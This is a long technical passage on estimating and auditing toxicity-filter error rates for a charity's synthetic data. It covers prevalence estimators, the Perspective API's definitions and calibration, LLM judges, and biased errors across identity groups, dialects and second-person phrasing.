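For the first batch, $\lambda$ is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 18%. If the filter is useless, $J$ and $\lambda$ are both 0, and the method uses only the human count. Fiedler contrasts this with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which becomes unstable as $J$ approaches 0.

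The gain in precision depends on how closely the filter agrees with the raters. In the charity's first audit, 500 human verdicts with the filter would give about as precise an estimate of prevalence as 700 without it. For a filter that only keeps or rejects, PPI++ is almost equivalent to weighting the two piles, so the charity loses little by sticking to weighting, which is simpler.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require stable error rates, but the human-checked sample has to come from the same population as the batch. If the charity applied the first audit's adjustment to the second batch, the basic version would give 10% + (18% − 20%), or 8%, when the true figure is nearer 5.8%. An enriched sample has to be weighted first. The method also treats the raters' labels as correct, including any that are wrong.

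### Judges with bounded error rates

A small audit gives only a rough idea of a filter's recall and specificity. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit both to a plausible range while estimating the prevalence. Their method finds the values that make all the observed verdicts most probable, but searches only within those limits. If $f = 1-c$ is the share of good items that the filter rejects, it maximises

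$$\begin{aligned}
\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(\pi s) + n_{10}\log(\pi(1-s)) \\
&+ n_{01}\log((1-\pi)f) + n_{00}\log((1-\pi)(1-f)) \\
&+ m_1\log r + m_0\log(1-r),
\end{aligned}$$

with $r = \pi s + (1-\pi)f$. The $n$ terms are counts from the human-checked sample. Their first digit is 1 if raters called the item bad, and their second is 1 if the filter rejected it. The counts $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the rejected and kept items that nobody checked.

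The limits come from 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human labels. With the labels from the charity's first audit, the method would search for a recall between about 61% and 72% and a false-rejection rate between about 8% and 12%. More labels would narrow these ranges.

Narrow limits make the estimate less variable, but limits that exclude the true value bias it. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which the error rates are fixed at single values. If those values are wrong, the bias remains however much data the team collects, so the method can be more accurate than the alternatives with small samples but less accurate with large ones. At a prevalence of 5.8%, a small mistake in the false-rejection rate causes about 16 times as much bias as an equal mistake in recall. This sensitivity is also why the Rogan-Gladen estimate failed on the charity's second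 batch, so the charity should take particular care to measure how often its filter rejects good sentences.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. On Jigsaw, a collection of toxic comments, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified comments, using another model as the judge. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often a model gave unsafe answers. The method's average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the competing methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and allows a different error rate in each group. It cut the squared error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and over 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

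This would help the charity if it could afford only a small audit. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover limits estimated from the same labels as the prevalence, so the evidence for using them that way comes from experiments. The method also assumes that the same generator produced the checked and unchecked items, so the charity would still need a new human-checked sample after switching to a newer model.

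## Where toxicity classifiers and raters disagree

Many apparent errors in toxicity filtering arise because the classifier and the raters define toxicity differently. For most of the past decade, researchers took their definition from one tool, the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It scores any short text for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One word, several constructs

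Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that the people who labelled its training data needed only one of the two to call a comment toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reprints a lightly adapted version of their instructions, which defines toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user out of a discussion. A rater in a hurry will probably treat rudeness as enough, though "otherwise" could also mean that rudeness matters only because it drives people away.

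The condition about leaving has its own problems. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so a comment that drives some readers away may keep others reading. The charity's sentences also aren't part of any discussion, so its raters would have to imagine one for each of the 10,000 sentences.

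Toxicity also differs from hate speech. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers attacks and demeaning language aimed at people because of their religion, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. "Your repairs team are useless idiots" is toxic but isn't hate speech.

Whether a text violates policy depends on an organisation's rules, not on its tone. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politely worded request for ways to hide "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. An answer could help someone misrepresent their finances, so a safety policy might forbid it, but a toxicity rater would not object to the wording.

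Four sentences that might turn up in the charity's batch show how far the definitions diverge:

| Sentence | Toxic? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted slur: "The man upstairs called my son a [slur]." | No, the sender is reporting abuse | No |
| Counterspeech: "Anyone who wants Muslims out of this block is an idiot." | Yes, if rudeness is enough | No, the insult is aimed at people for their views |
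| Polite demeaning claim: "Families like theirs would be happier living among their own kind." | Unclear, since the wording is civil but could drive its targets away | Yes |
| Fiction: "'Out, you filthy foreigners,' snarled the landlord in my story." | The landlord's line is, but the story may not be | The same |

A policy could allow or forbid any of them. The charity would presumably keep the first, because tenants report abuse and the sorter has to recognise those messages as complaints.

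VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes tests of Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, by researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of texts that denounced hate speech by quoting it or referring to it directly. It scores each text without information about the speaker, the audience or what came before.

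Human raters also find these cases hard. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure how to treat quoted abuse, satire, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis, because the instructions didn't cover them. The charity can settle such cases in its guidelines, but unless it also gives the filter the same rules, some of the filter's "errors" will only reflect a different definition of toxicity.

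### High scores after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues' 2021 experiment is still a good warning for anyone who tunes a generator against a filter, though its language models are long obsolete. The DeepMind team tried three ways of making a language model less toxic. They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They screened the model's output with a second classifier, giving the model up to four attempts to produce a text that scored below 0.01. They also steered the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. They tested each version by having it continue openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of about 100,000 snippets of web text.

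The methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. In 25 attempts per opening, the original model produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 44% of the non-toxic openings. With all three methods in use, that share fell to 1%.

The team then had at least three raters from a pool of 49 judge each of 300 continuations per version of the model. Because high scores had become rare, the team oversampled texts that scored high and weighted the ratings to compensate. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the original model's texts, well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The work was also unpleasant, and about 62% of the raters said at some point that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language.

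Average human ratings were generally lower for the versions of the model that Perspective scored as less toxic, so the detoxification methods had worked to some extent. High scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic texts than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective marked as probably toxic were false alarms.

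The evidence is weakest for the highest band of scores, which included only three of the texts rated for the version with all three methods. Agreement also did not always get worse as the team added methods. The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the original model and 0.17 for a version with strict data filtering and output screening, but it returned to 0.49 when the team added steering to that version.

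Much of the rise in the share of flags that are false alarms comes from toxic texts becoming rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 800 toxic texts and 180 harmless ones, so 82% of its flags are right. If the developers improve the generator until only 50 of 10,000 texts are toxic, the same classifier flags 40 toxic texts and 199 harmless ones, so only 17% of its flags are right.

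Selection also makes high toxicity scores less reliable. In Welbl and colleagues' output screening, most texts reached Perspective only after another classifier had passed them. A high Perspective score on such a text meant that the two classifiers disagreed, and Perspective was more likely than usual to be wrong. Toxic text that both classifiers missed got through. Measured toxicity can therefore fall faster than real toxicity, and Welbl and colleagues thought it unclear whether lowering the scores further would make any difference to people.

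The charity would run into this problem if it kept rewriting its generation prompts until the toxicity classifier rejected almost nothing. Most of the few remaining rejections would probably be mistakes, and the low rejection rate wouldn't measure the kinds of toxicity the classifier could never detect.

### A decade of relying on one tool

Researchers kept using Perspective for many purposes. Hartmann and colleagues count 83 papers that tested it as a classifier, 50 that used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models, in addition to 18 critiques of the tool.

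During those years Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or publishing a list of changes. The review cites researchers who rescored the unchanged text of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. The later version may well have been more accurate, since slurs and coded language change and a classifier has to be updated to recognise them. But any difference between old and new scores partly reflected the retraining.

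Some researchers also used Perspective to measure things it wasn't built for. On tweets from members of Congress, its scores never exceeded an F1 of 0.33 against human labels for political incivility, whatever the threshold. This shows that a toxicity score can't substitute for a measure of political incivility, but it isn't evidence that Perspective is bad at detecting toxicity, because the two are different constructs.

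Hartmann and colleagues' most serious criticism is circularity. Researchers used Perspective to label data, trained models on those labels, and then used Perspective to evaluate the models. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes scored well because the evaluation repeated them. Filtering creates a similar problem. If Perspective wrongly removes harmless text from the training data, often text by or about minorities, a later evaluation with Perspective can't detect the loss. Welbl and colleagues knew of this danger and screened outputs with a separate classifier, though they still used Perspective to filter the training data.

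The charity's classifier removed every sentence that scored above 0.5. Testing the remaining sentences with the same classifier would be circular, because it would label none of them toxic even if some were.

Nobody will be able to repeat measurements made with Perspective once the service closes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until December 31, 2026, and the company won't directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that others can still study it. They acknowledge that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

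### Is a score of 0.7 a probability?

Researchers disagree about whether a threshold of 0.5 on Perspective's scores separates texts that are probably toxic from texts that probably aren't.

An API reference hosted by Chromium calls the default output "probability scores". Developer documentation quoted in a GitHub question explains that a score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* accepts this interpretation because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression, which adjusts scores to match observed rates while preserving their order. Welbl and colleagues agree and add that a score of 0.7 means more certainty than 0.5, not worse toxicity. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) goes further and takes 0.7 to mean that 7 in 10 people would find the comment toxic.

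Hartmann and colleagues reply that the scores don't correspond to any real-world quantity. They cite Jigsaw's technical documentation, in which the company says it normalised scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

Human raters often find text benign that classifiers score as toxic. For *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues had five people label each of 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 UK election, drawn evenly from across the range of classifier scores. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a 20% chance that the majority would call the tweet toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), benign comments outnumbered toxic ones in almost every score band, and even in the highest the two were about equal. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!"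 scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because a score can only be calibrated for a particular population. Suppose a score $s$ is a correct probability on a dataset that is half toxic. In a batch with prevalence $\pi$, if nothing but the prevalence differs, the probability becomes

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

If 10% of the batch is toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has about a 21% chance of being toxic. This is close to what Vidgen and colleagues measured, but the match may be a coincidence. Nobody knows how many of those tweets were actually toxic, and political abuse on Twitter probably differed in other ways from the comments Jigsaw used.

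The "7 in 10 people" reading is harder to defend because it assumes that the classifier's uncertainty about a text equals the share of readers who would object to it. The compliment that scored 0.83 shows how wrong this assumption can be for a single text.

The charity can use the scores to rank items and choose its threshold from its own human labels. If it needs probabilities, Vidgen and colleagues recommend labelling items from across the whole range of scores and fitting a new curve to the results. On tweets held back for testing, this cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and label, from 0.25 to 0.06.

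### Current classifiers and LLM judges

People wrote the election tweets and forum comments. For *HateBench*, Shen and colleagues instead collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models. Two of the paper's authors labelled each text as hate speech or not, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement (alpha) was 0.846 overall, but only 0.61 for texts by OPT, one of the weaker models. Shen and colleagues then ran eight detectors on the texts.

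Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, later gave the same texts to an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini. The last column below estimates precision for a batch in which only 5% of the texts are hateful, assuming that each detector's error rates stay the same:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 81% | 89% | 33% |
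| OpenAI's moderation service | 90% | 81% | 20% |
| Perspective | 87% | 77% | 17% |
| Detoxify (original) | 86% | 72% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 92% | 82% | 21% |

Nearly half of the *HateBench* texts are hateful, which makes every detector look precise. In a batch more like the charity's second one, most rejections would be mistakes, even with the best detector in the table. TweetHate, a small open classifier trained on tweets, would reject the smallest amount of good text but miss the most hate speech. The LLM judge caught more hate speech, but its F1 of 0.865 was almost the same as TweetHate's 0.864.

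Perspective did much worse on texts by GPT-4 (F1 of 0.621) than on texts by GPT-3.5 (0.878). One reason was that 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts correctly. Both generators are now old, but a team that switches to a newer one should still expect its filter's error rates to change, as the charity's did.

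GPT-5-mini matched the human labels on 86.4% of the texts. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, so most of its errors were rejections of harmless text. It disagreed with the human labels most often on texts generated by OPT, at 29%, and the human labellers also disagreed with each other most on those texts.

Becker and colleagues also generated a new dataset with nine models, labelled 900 of its texts by hand, and found 87.6% agreement with the judge. This figure is slightly inflated by two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, which refused most requests and produced no hate speech. The judge matched the human label on all 200 of their texts, while agreement on the other 700 was 84%.

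The new dataset also shows that circularity isn't limited to Perspective. GPT-5-mini labelled nearly all of it, and when Becker and colleagues scored detectors against those labels, OpenAI's newer moderation model came first on every measure. They suspect this was because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini.

For toxicity itself, the most recent comparison uses human-written text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, gave eight LLM judges Perspective's definition, along with rules for borderline cases, and compared their verdicts with human labels on 766 Reddit posts. The humans had called 112 of the posts toxic. These four judges show the range:

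| Judge | Recall | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

All eight models were given the same written definition, but one caught nearly every toxic post and another missed more than half. A written definition evidently doesn't settle how rude a post must be to count as toxic, so the choice of model also sets the threshold.

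The best judge's kappa of 0.72 is slightly higher than the 0.69 the three human raters reached among themselves, but the comparison is unfair to the raters. Their agreement was measured before they discussed their disagreements, and only on about half the posts, which came from communities devoted to arguing about AI. The judge was scored on all the posts, against the labels from after the discussion. Zhang and colleagues also chose the judge because it did best on these same posts.

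GPT-5-mini had a precision of 82% in *HateBench* but 50% on the Reddit posts, because harmful items were much rarer on Reddit. It wrongly flagged similar shares of the harmless texts, about 18% in *HateBench* and about 17% on Reddit, although the two studies measured different constructs.

Guard models are classifiers trained to check requests and answers against a safety policy. They can catch harmful text that no toxicity classifier would flag, but general-purpose ones struggle with specialist subjects. Choi and colleagues had experts label a test set of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. Their guard model, ExpGuard, beat WildGuard, a leading general-purpose model, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. Human raters need specialist knowledge too, because someone who doesn't know what a haircut means in finance would probably pass a request to hide one.

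Hartmann and colleagues are not satisfied with any replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the charity's likely choice, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that users call. Some guard models accept a written policy in the prompt, so the charity could supply its own definition of toxicity, but it would then have to record every version of that prompt. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that a team has calibrated and can keep at a fixed version.

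### Toxicity without rude words

Missed toxicity is harder to find than false rejections, because it sits among thousands of acceptable sentences and often looks like them. Every stigmatising item in *SDARE-Bench* had passed five detectors. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that a reader can recognise only with background knowledge. Newer tools also have this problem. Becker and colleagues cite a recent benchmark, SoftHateBench, on which many systems that detect open hate miss hostility presented as a reasonable-sounding argument.

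Shen and colleagues found that the words that most influenced three of their classifiers were mostly names of groups, such as "gay" and "whites", or openly negative words, such as "inferior" and "burden". A classifier that depends on such words has few cues for detecting sentences that demean people by implication, and it tends to reject harmless sentences that name a group.

An LLM judge can draw on far more background knowledge than a classifier like Perspective. GPT-5-mini missed 8% of the hate speech in *HateBench*, while Perspective missed 13%. This advantage may not carry over to subtler text, because the prompts behind *HateBench* were simple and much of the resulting hate speech is probably easy to recognise.

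Raters can miss implied insults too. "They'd be happier somewhere else" might come from a kind neighbour or a hostile one, and Welbl and colleagues found that texts often lacked the context a rater would need to tell the difference. A random sample of 300 kept sentences may contain only one or two such remarks, so the charity would do better to oversample kept sentences that mention a group of people.

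## Errors that fall unevenly across groups and phrasings

Reading extra sentences about particular groups also lets the charity test whether its filter's errors are concentrated in those groups. A single error rate for the whole batch can't show this, so the charity has to calculate two rates for each group, dialect or kind of phrasing. The false-rejection rate is the share of good sentences the filter rejects, and the miss rate is the share of bad sentences it keeps. If either rate differs between groups, the filter has differential error.

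### Equal agreement, unequal losses

Suppose the charity audits 200 sentences that mention the sender's religion and 200 that don't, and the raters call 30 sentences bad in each set:

| | Mentions religion | No mention |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sentences rejected | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Good sentences rejected | 22 of 170 | 4 of 170 |
| Agreement with raters | 88% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.63 | 0.40 |
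| False-rejection rate | 13% | 2% |
| Miss rate | 7% | 67% |

The filter agrees with the raters equally often on both sets, but it is too strict with sentences that mention religion, discarding 13% of the good ones. It is too lenient with the other set, where it discards almost no good sentences but 20 of the 186 it keeps are bad. The charity wouldn't have discovered the lost sentences by calculating kappa for each set, because kappa is higher for the set where the filter discards more good sentences.

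The gap between the false-rejection rates is about 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 16. The charity can measure it this precisely only because it drew 200 sentences of each kind. If a random sample of 500 contained 25 sentences that mentioned religion, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, and the charity couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

### Identity terms and dialect

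In the best-known case of uneven error, Jigsaw researchers reported in 2018 that an early toxicity model scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) explains that identity terms appeared too often in the abusive training examples. If most of the training comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier can reduce its training error by treating the word as evidence of an insult. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw then ran a public competition on this failure.

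The problem persisted three years later. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on their most strictly filtered data, and 30.2% of its continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Dialect causes similar errors. In 2019 Maarten Sap and others found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if the tweets were in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Another team trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets that year and found racial bias in all five.

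The human labels were part of the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts that people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once Sap's team told them its likely dialect. In an audit, raters who misread a dialect the way the filter does will confirm its mistakes, so the charity would count those false rejections as correct and underestimate the gap between dialects. The charity has one advantage over people who label tweets: because it wrote the generation prompts, it knows what kind of sender each sentence is supposed to come from and can tell the raters.

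### Where current tools stand

More recent audits find the same faults in commercial services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five services. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, while missing coded hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

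There is less evidence for languages other than English. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. *SITO* (2026) is an audit of a commercial child-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The audit notes that the vendor had no figure for how often the service flagged harmless text.

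For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared how often filters and safety classifiers flagged web sentences that mentioned different groups. They tested four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guard models. The table shows the three guard models and one filter, a list of sexual vocabulary:

| Share flagged | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
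|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are high because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one of the four filters. They also measure how often a filter flagged sentences, not how often it was wrong. If more of the web sentences about women were pornographic adverts, even a perfect filter would flag sentences about women more often. Llama Guard's most extreme figure, 95.9% for mentions of Central Americans against 26.2% for other regions, may come from a batch of similar pages, since a region needed only 50 sentences to be included in the analysis.

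Human verdicts could show whether false-rejection rates differ between groups, and Stranisci and colleagues collected some. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. But the team deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures don't apply to the whole collection. They also combine all the groups. The study gives good evidence that these systems remove a lot of acceptable text and flag some groups more than others, but it doesn't establish that the false-rejection rate is higher for transgender people or women.

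*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares automatic filters with human judgments of 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. Across all three slurs, the kappas between these judgments and the verdicts of eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, were between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, the highest was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

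The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderation systems. Several received only the text, without the raters' assumption about the author, and WildGuard is designed to judge requests to a chatbot, which these posts were not. The models, including GPT-4o, are also old, so newer ones may do better. But even a better model will lack the same information if it sees only an isolated sentence.

Welbl and colleagues thought that synthetic data should not contain reclaimed slurs, because a language model belongs to no community that could have reclaimed them, but they accepted that some applications would be exceptions. The charity's sorter may be an exception, because its generator writes in the voices of invented tenants, and real tenants will write to the charity in whatever words they normally use.

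### What filtering costs the trained model

A model trained on filtered text can pick up the filter's uneven errors. Welbl and colleagues measured this in the models they had trained on web documents filtered by Perspective. The filter kept 85% of the documents at a threshold of 0.2, 57% at 0.1, and 22% at 0.05.

They then calculated each model's loss on various texts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so a higher loss means the model has learned less about that kind of writing. The strictest filter raised the overall loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third the size.

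Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English already had a loss of 5.53, against 4.77 for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans, and filtering widened the gap. African American English made up only 0.07% of the documents before filtering.

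Some of this might have happened with any cut of that size, since a random 22% of the documents would also contain less text in a rare dialect. That explanation fits the results for Hispanic Americans less well, since the unfiltered model had handled that group best.

The team also gave the models prompts in the two dialects. The unfiltered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 72% of the African American English prompts and 59% of the others. After the strictest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters found no such gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity scores for the two dialects were 0.11 and 0.10 respectively for the unfiltered model, and 0.02 and 0.04 for the filtered one. With 100 continuations per group, the raters could have missed a small difference, but a team that relied on the automatic scores would have concluded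 that the model was much more toxic in African American English.

Loss is a poor alarm when a team filters a generator's output instead of its training data. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token (a word or piece of a word) on a text of $n$ tokens can't rise by more than

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose a filter let through only one in a hundred texts about female actors. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token would rise by at most $\ln(100)/100$, or 0.046, which is tiny compared with losses of 3 or more. This damage is easier to detect by counting how many sentences about each group enter and leave the filter, then having people check the rejected ones.

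### Swapping the group and keeping the label

If a filter has learned that "gay" signals an insult, one remedy is to train it on pairs of texts that differ only in the group they mention. Google did this for its family of safety classifiers, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes. Most of the training data was synthetic, and three raters labelled each item, with the majority deciding. The team then expanded the data in these steps:

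1. A language model looked for identity terms in each text, such as "male" or "Japanese".
2. The program picked another term from the same category at random, and a language model rewrote the text with the new term, preserving its meaning and grammar.
3. People removed bad rewrites.
4. The new text kept the old text's label.

The method works well for "My Hindu neighbour helped me carry the boxes". It produces the same harmless sentence about a Sikh or Catholic neighbour, and the classifier learns that the religion doesn't matter. The team gets extra examples without paying raters to label them from scratch.

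Keeping a text's label after swapping the group it mentions is a mistake when the group is part of what makes the text harmful or harmless. For example, if a gay man uses a reclaimed slur about himself and his friends and the swap makes him straight, the same words may become an insult. The remark that the repairs will be done by Friday because the neighbours are Polish relies on a stereotype about Poles, and makes little sense if the neighbours are Danish. An outdated word for one group may be offensive while its counterpart for another group is neutral.

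Step 3 catches these cases only if the people doing it check whether the old label still fits as well as whether the new sentence reads well. The ShieldGemma team acknowledges that label discrepancies may remain after a swap. It reports the classifiers' accuracy by type of harm but not by identity group, so its results can't show how much the swaps helped. A team using this method could have raters label a random sample of the swapped texts without seeing the original labels. Inheriting labels is reasonable if the raters change 1% of them, but if they change 15%, the swapped texts would train the classifier to make mistakes.

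Giving a classifier a rule for the exceptions may help a little. When Chance and Chang specified in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the classifier's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to the classifier becoming more lenient in general, because its scores also fell for hateful uses. But the scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones, so the rule seems to have helped the classifier somewhat in telling the two apart.

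Teams also test a finished filter by swapping one group's name for another and counting how often the verdict changes. A changed verdict is a clear error if the correct label stayed the same, but unchanged verdicts prove little. A filter that rejects every sentence mentioning any religion will never change its verdict when "Hindu" becomes "Catholic". Teams could catch this filter by also deleting the religion from each sentence. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which covers models that simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, similarly notes that a low rate of changes doesn't guarantee fairness and that a change isn't always due to stereotyping.

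*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), a study of harm in combined images and text, looks at pairs in which the edit should change the label. It reports the share of these pairs in which the verdict changed and the share in which both verdicts were right. If a filter changes its verdict on 60 of 100 pairs and gets both verdicts right on 45, the other 15 changes were in the wrong direction.

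### The word "you"

Filters can also treat phrasings unequally, in ways that nobody would think to look for. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments that people had posted on news sites. Crowd raters had judged each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so, which was true of 7.6%. Yue and Vance gave the same question to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 and, on a sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They then looked only at the comments that the crowd had called non-toxic, and counted the second-person words in each, such as "you" and "your":

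| Share of non-toxic comments flagged | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| A single rater | 6% | 10% |

The single rater is one of a comment's own raters, compared with the majority of the others. Haiku's rate also rose among comments of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

Comments that say "you" might still be ruder on average, so the researchers swapped pronouns to isolate the word's effect. Replacing "you" with "they" in a sample of clearly non-toxic replies from deep in discussions lowered the share that Haiku flagged as toxic from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other deep replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. For example, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". The pronoun itself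 therefore causes some of the false alarms.

This test also keeps the old label after a swap, and nobody asked people to judge the rewritten comments. The crowd's labels are open to question too. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many people would agree with Haiku that it is. Subtle rudeness can't explain most of the pattern, though, because Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8.3% to 42.9% among comments on which no rater had ticked anything, not even "insult".

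### How a pronoun creates a false trend

The errors matter because "you" is more common deeper in a thread. Only 23% of the non-toxic comments that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A researcher studying whether discussions get nastier as they go on would get opposite answers from the crowd and from Haiku. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" throughout a 5% sample of the articles' discussions, two thirds of the discrepancy disappeared.

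Let $L$ be the trend by the raters' labels, $s$ the model's recall and $f$ its false-rejection rate. The trend by the model's labels is then

$$L_{\text{model}} = (s - f)\,L + S_{\text{FP}} + S_{\text{TP}},$$

where $S_{\text{FP}}$ and $S_{\text{TP}}$ measure how far the model's false alarms and its correct detections vary with depth. If they don't vary, both terms are zero and the errors only make the trend look weaker. To create a trend or reverse one, the errors have to follow depth.

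A small difference in error rates can create a false trend. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of a thread, and a model catches 80% of them at every depth. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top and one percentage point more at each level below. The measured toxicity rate will rise from 12.5% at the top to 17.9% six levels down, though the true rate is constant. If comments are spread evenly over those seven levels, the model's kappa is a respectable 0.58.

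Even with a kappa of 0.9, a model's errors could make toxicity appear to rise or fall with depth in a thread. Kappa depends on how many comments fall in each cell of the two-by-two table, regardless of where those comments are in the discussions. In this collection, a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd would still wrongly flag about 8,800 comments and miss as many. If the false alarms were all deep in threads and the misses all near the top, toxicity would appear to rise by 1.65 points per level. If the positions were reversed, it would appear to fall by 1.30. For the same reason, the charity's overall kappa can't be used to judge how its errors affect religious senders.

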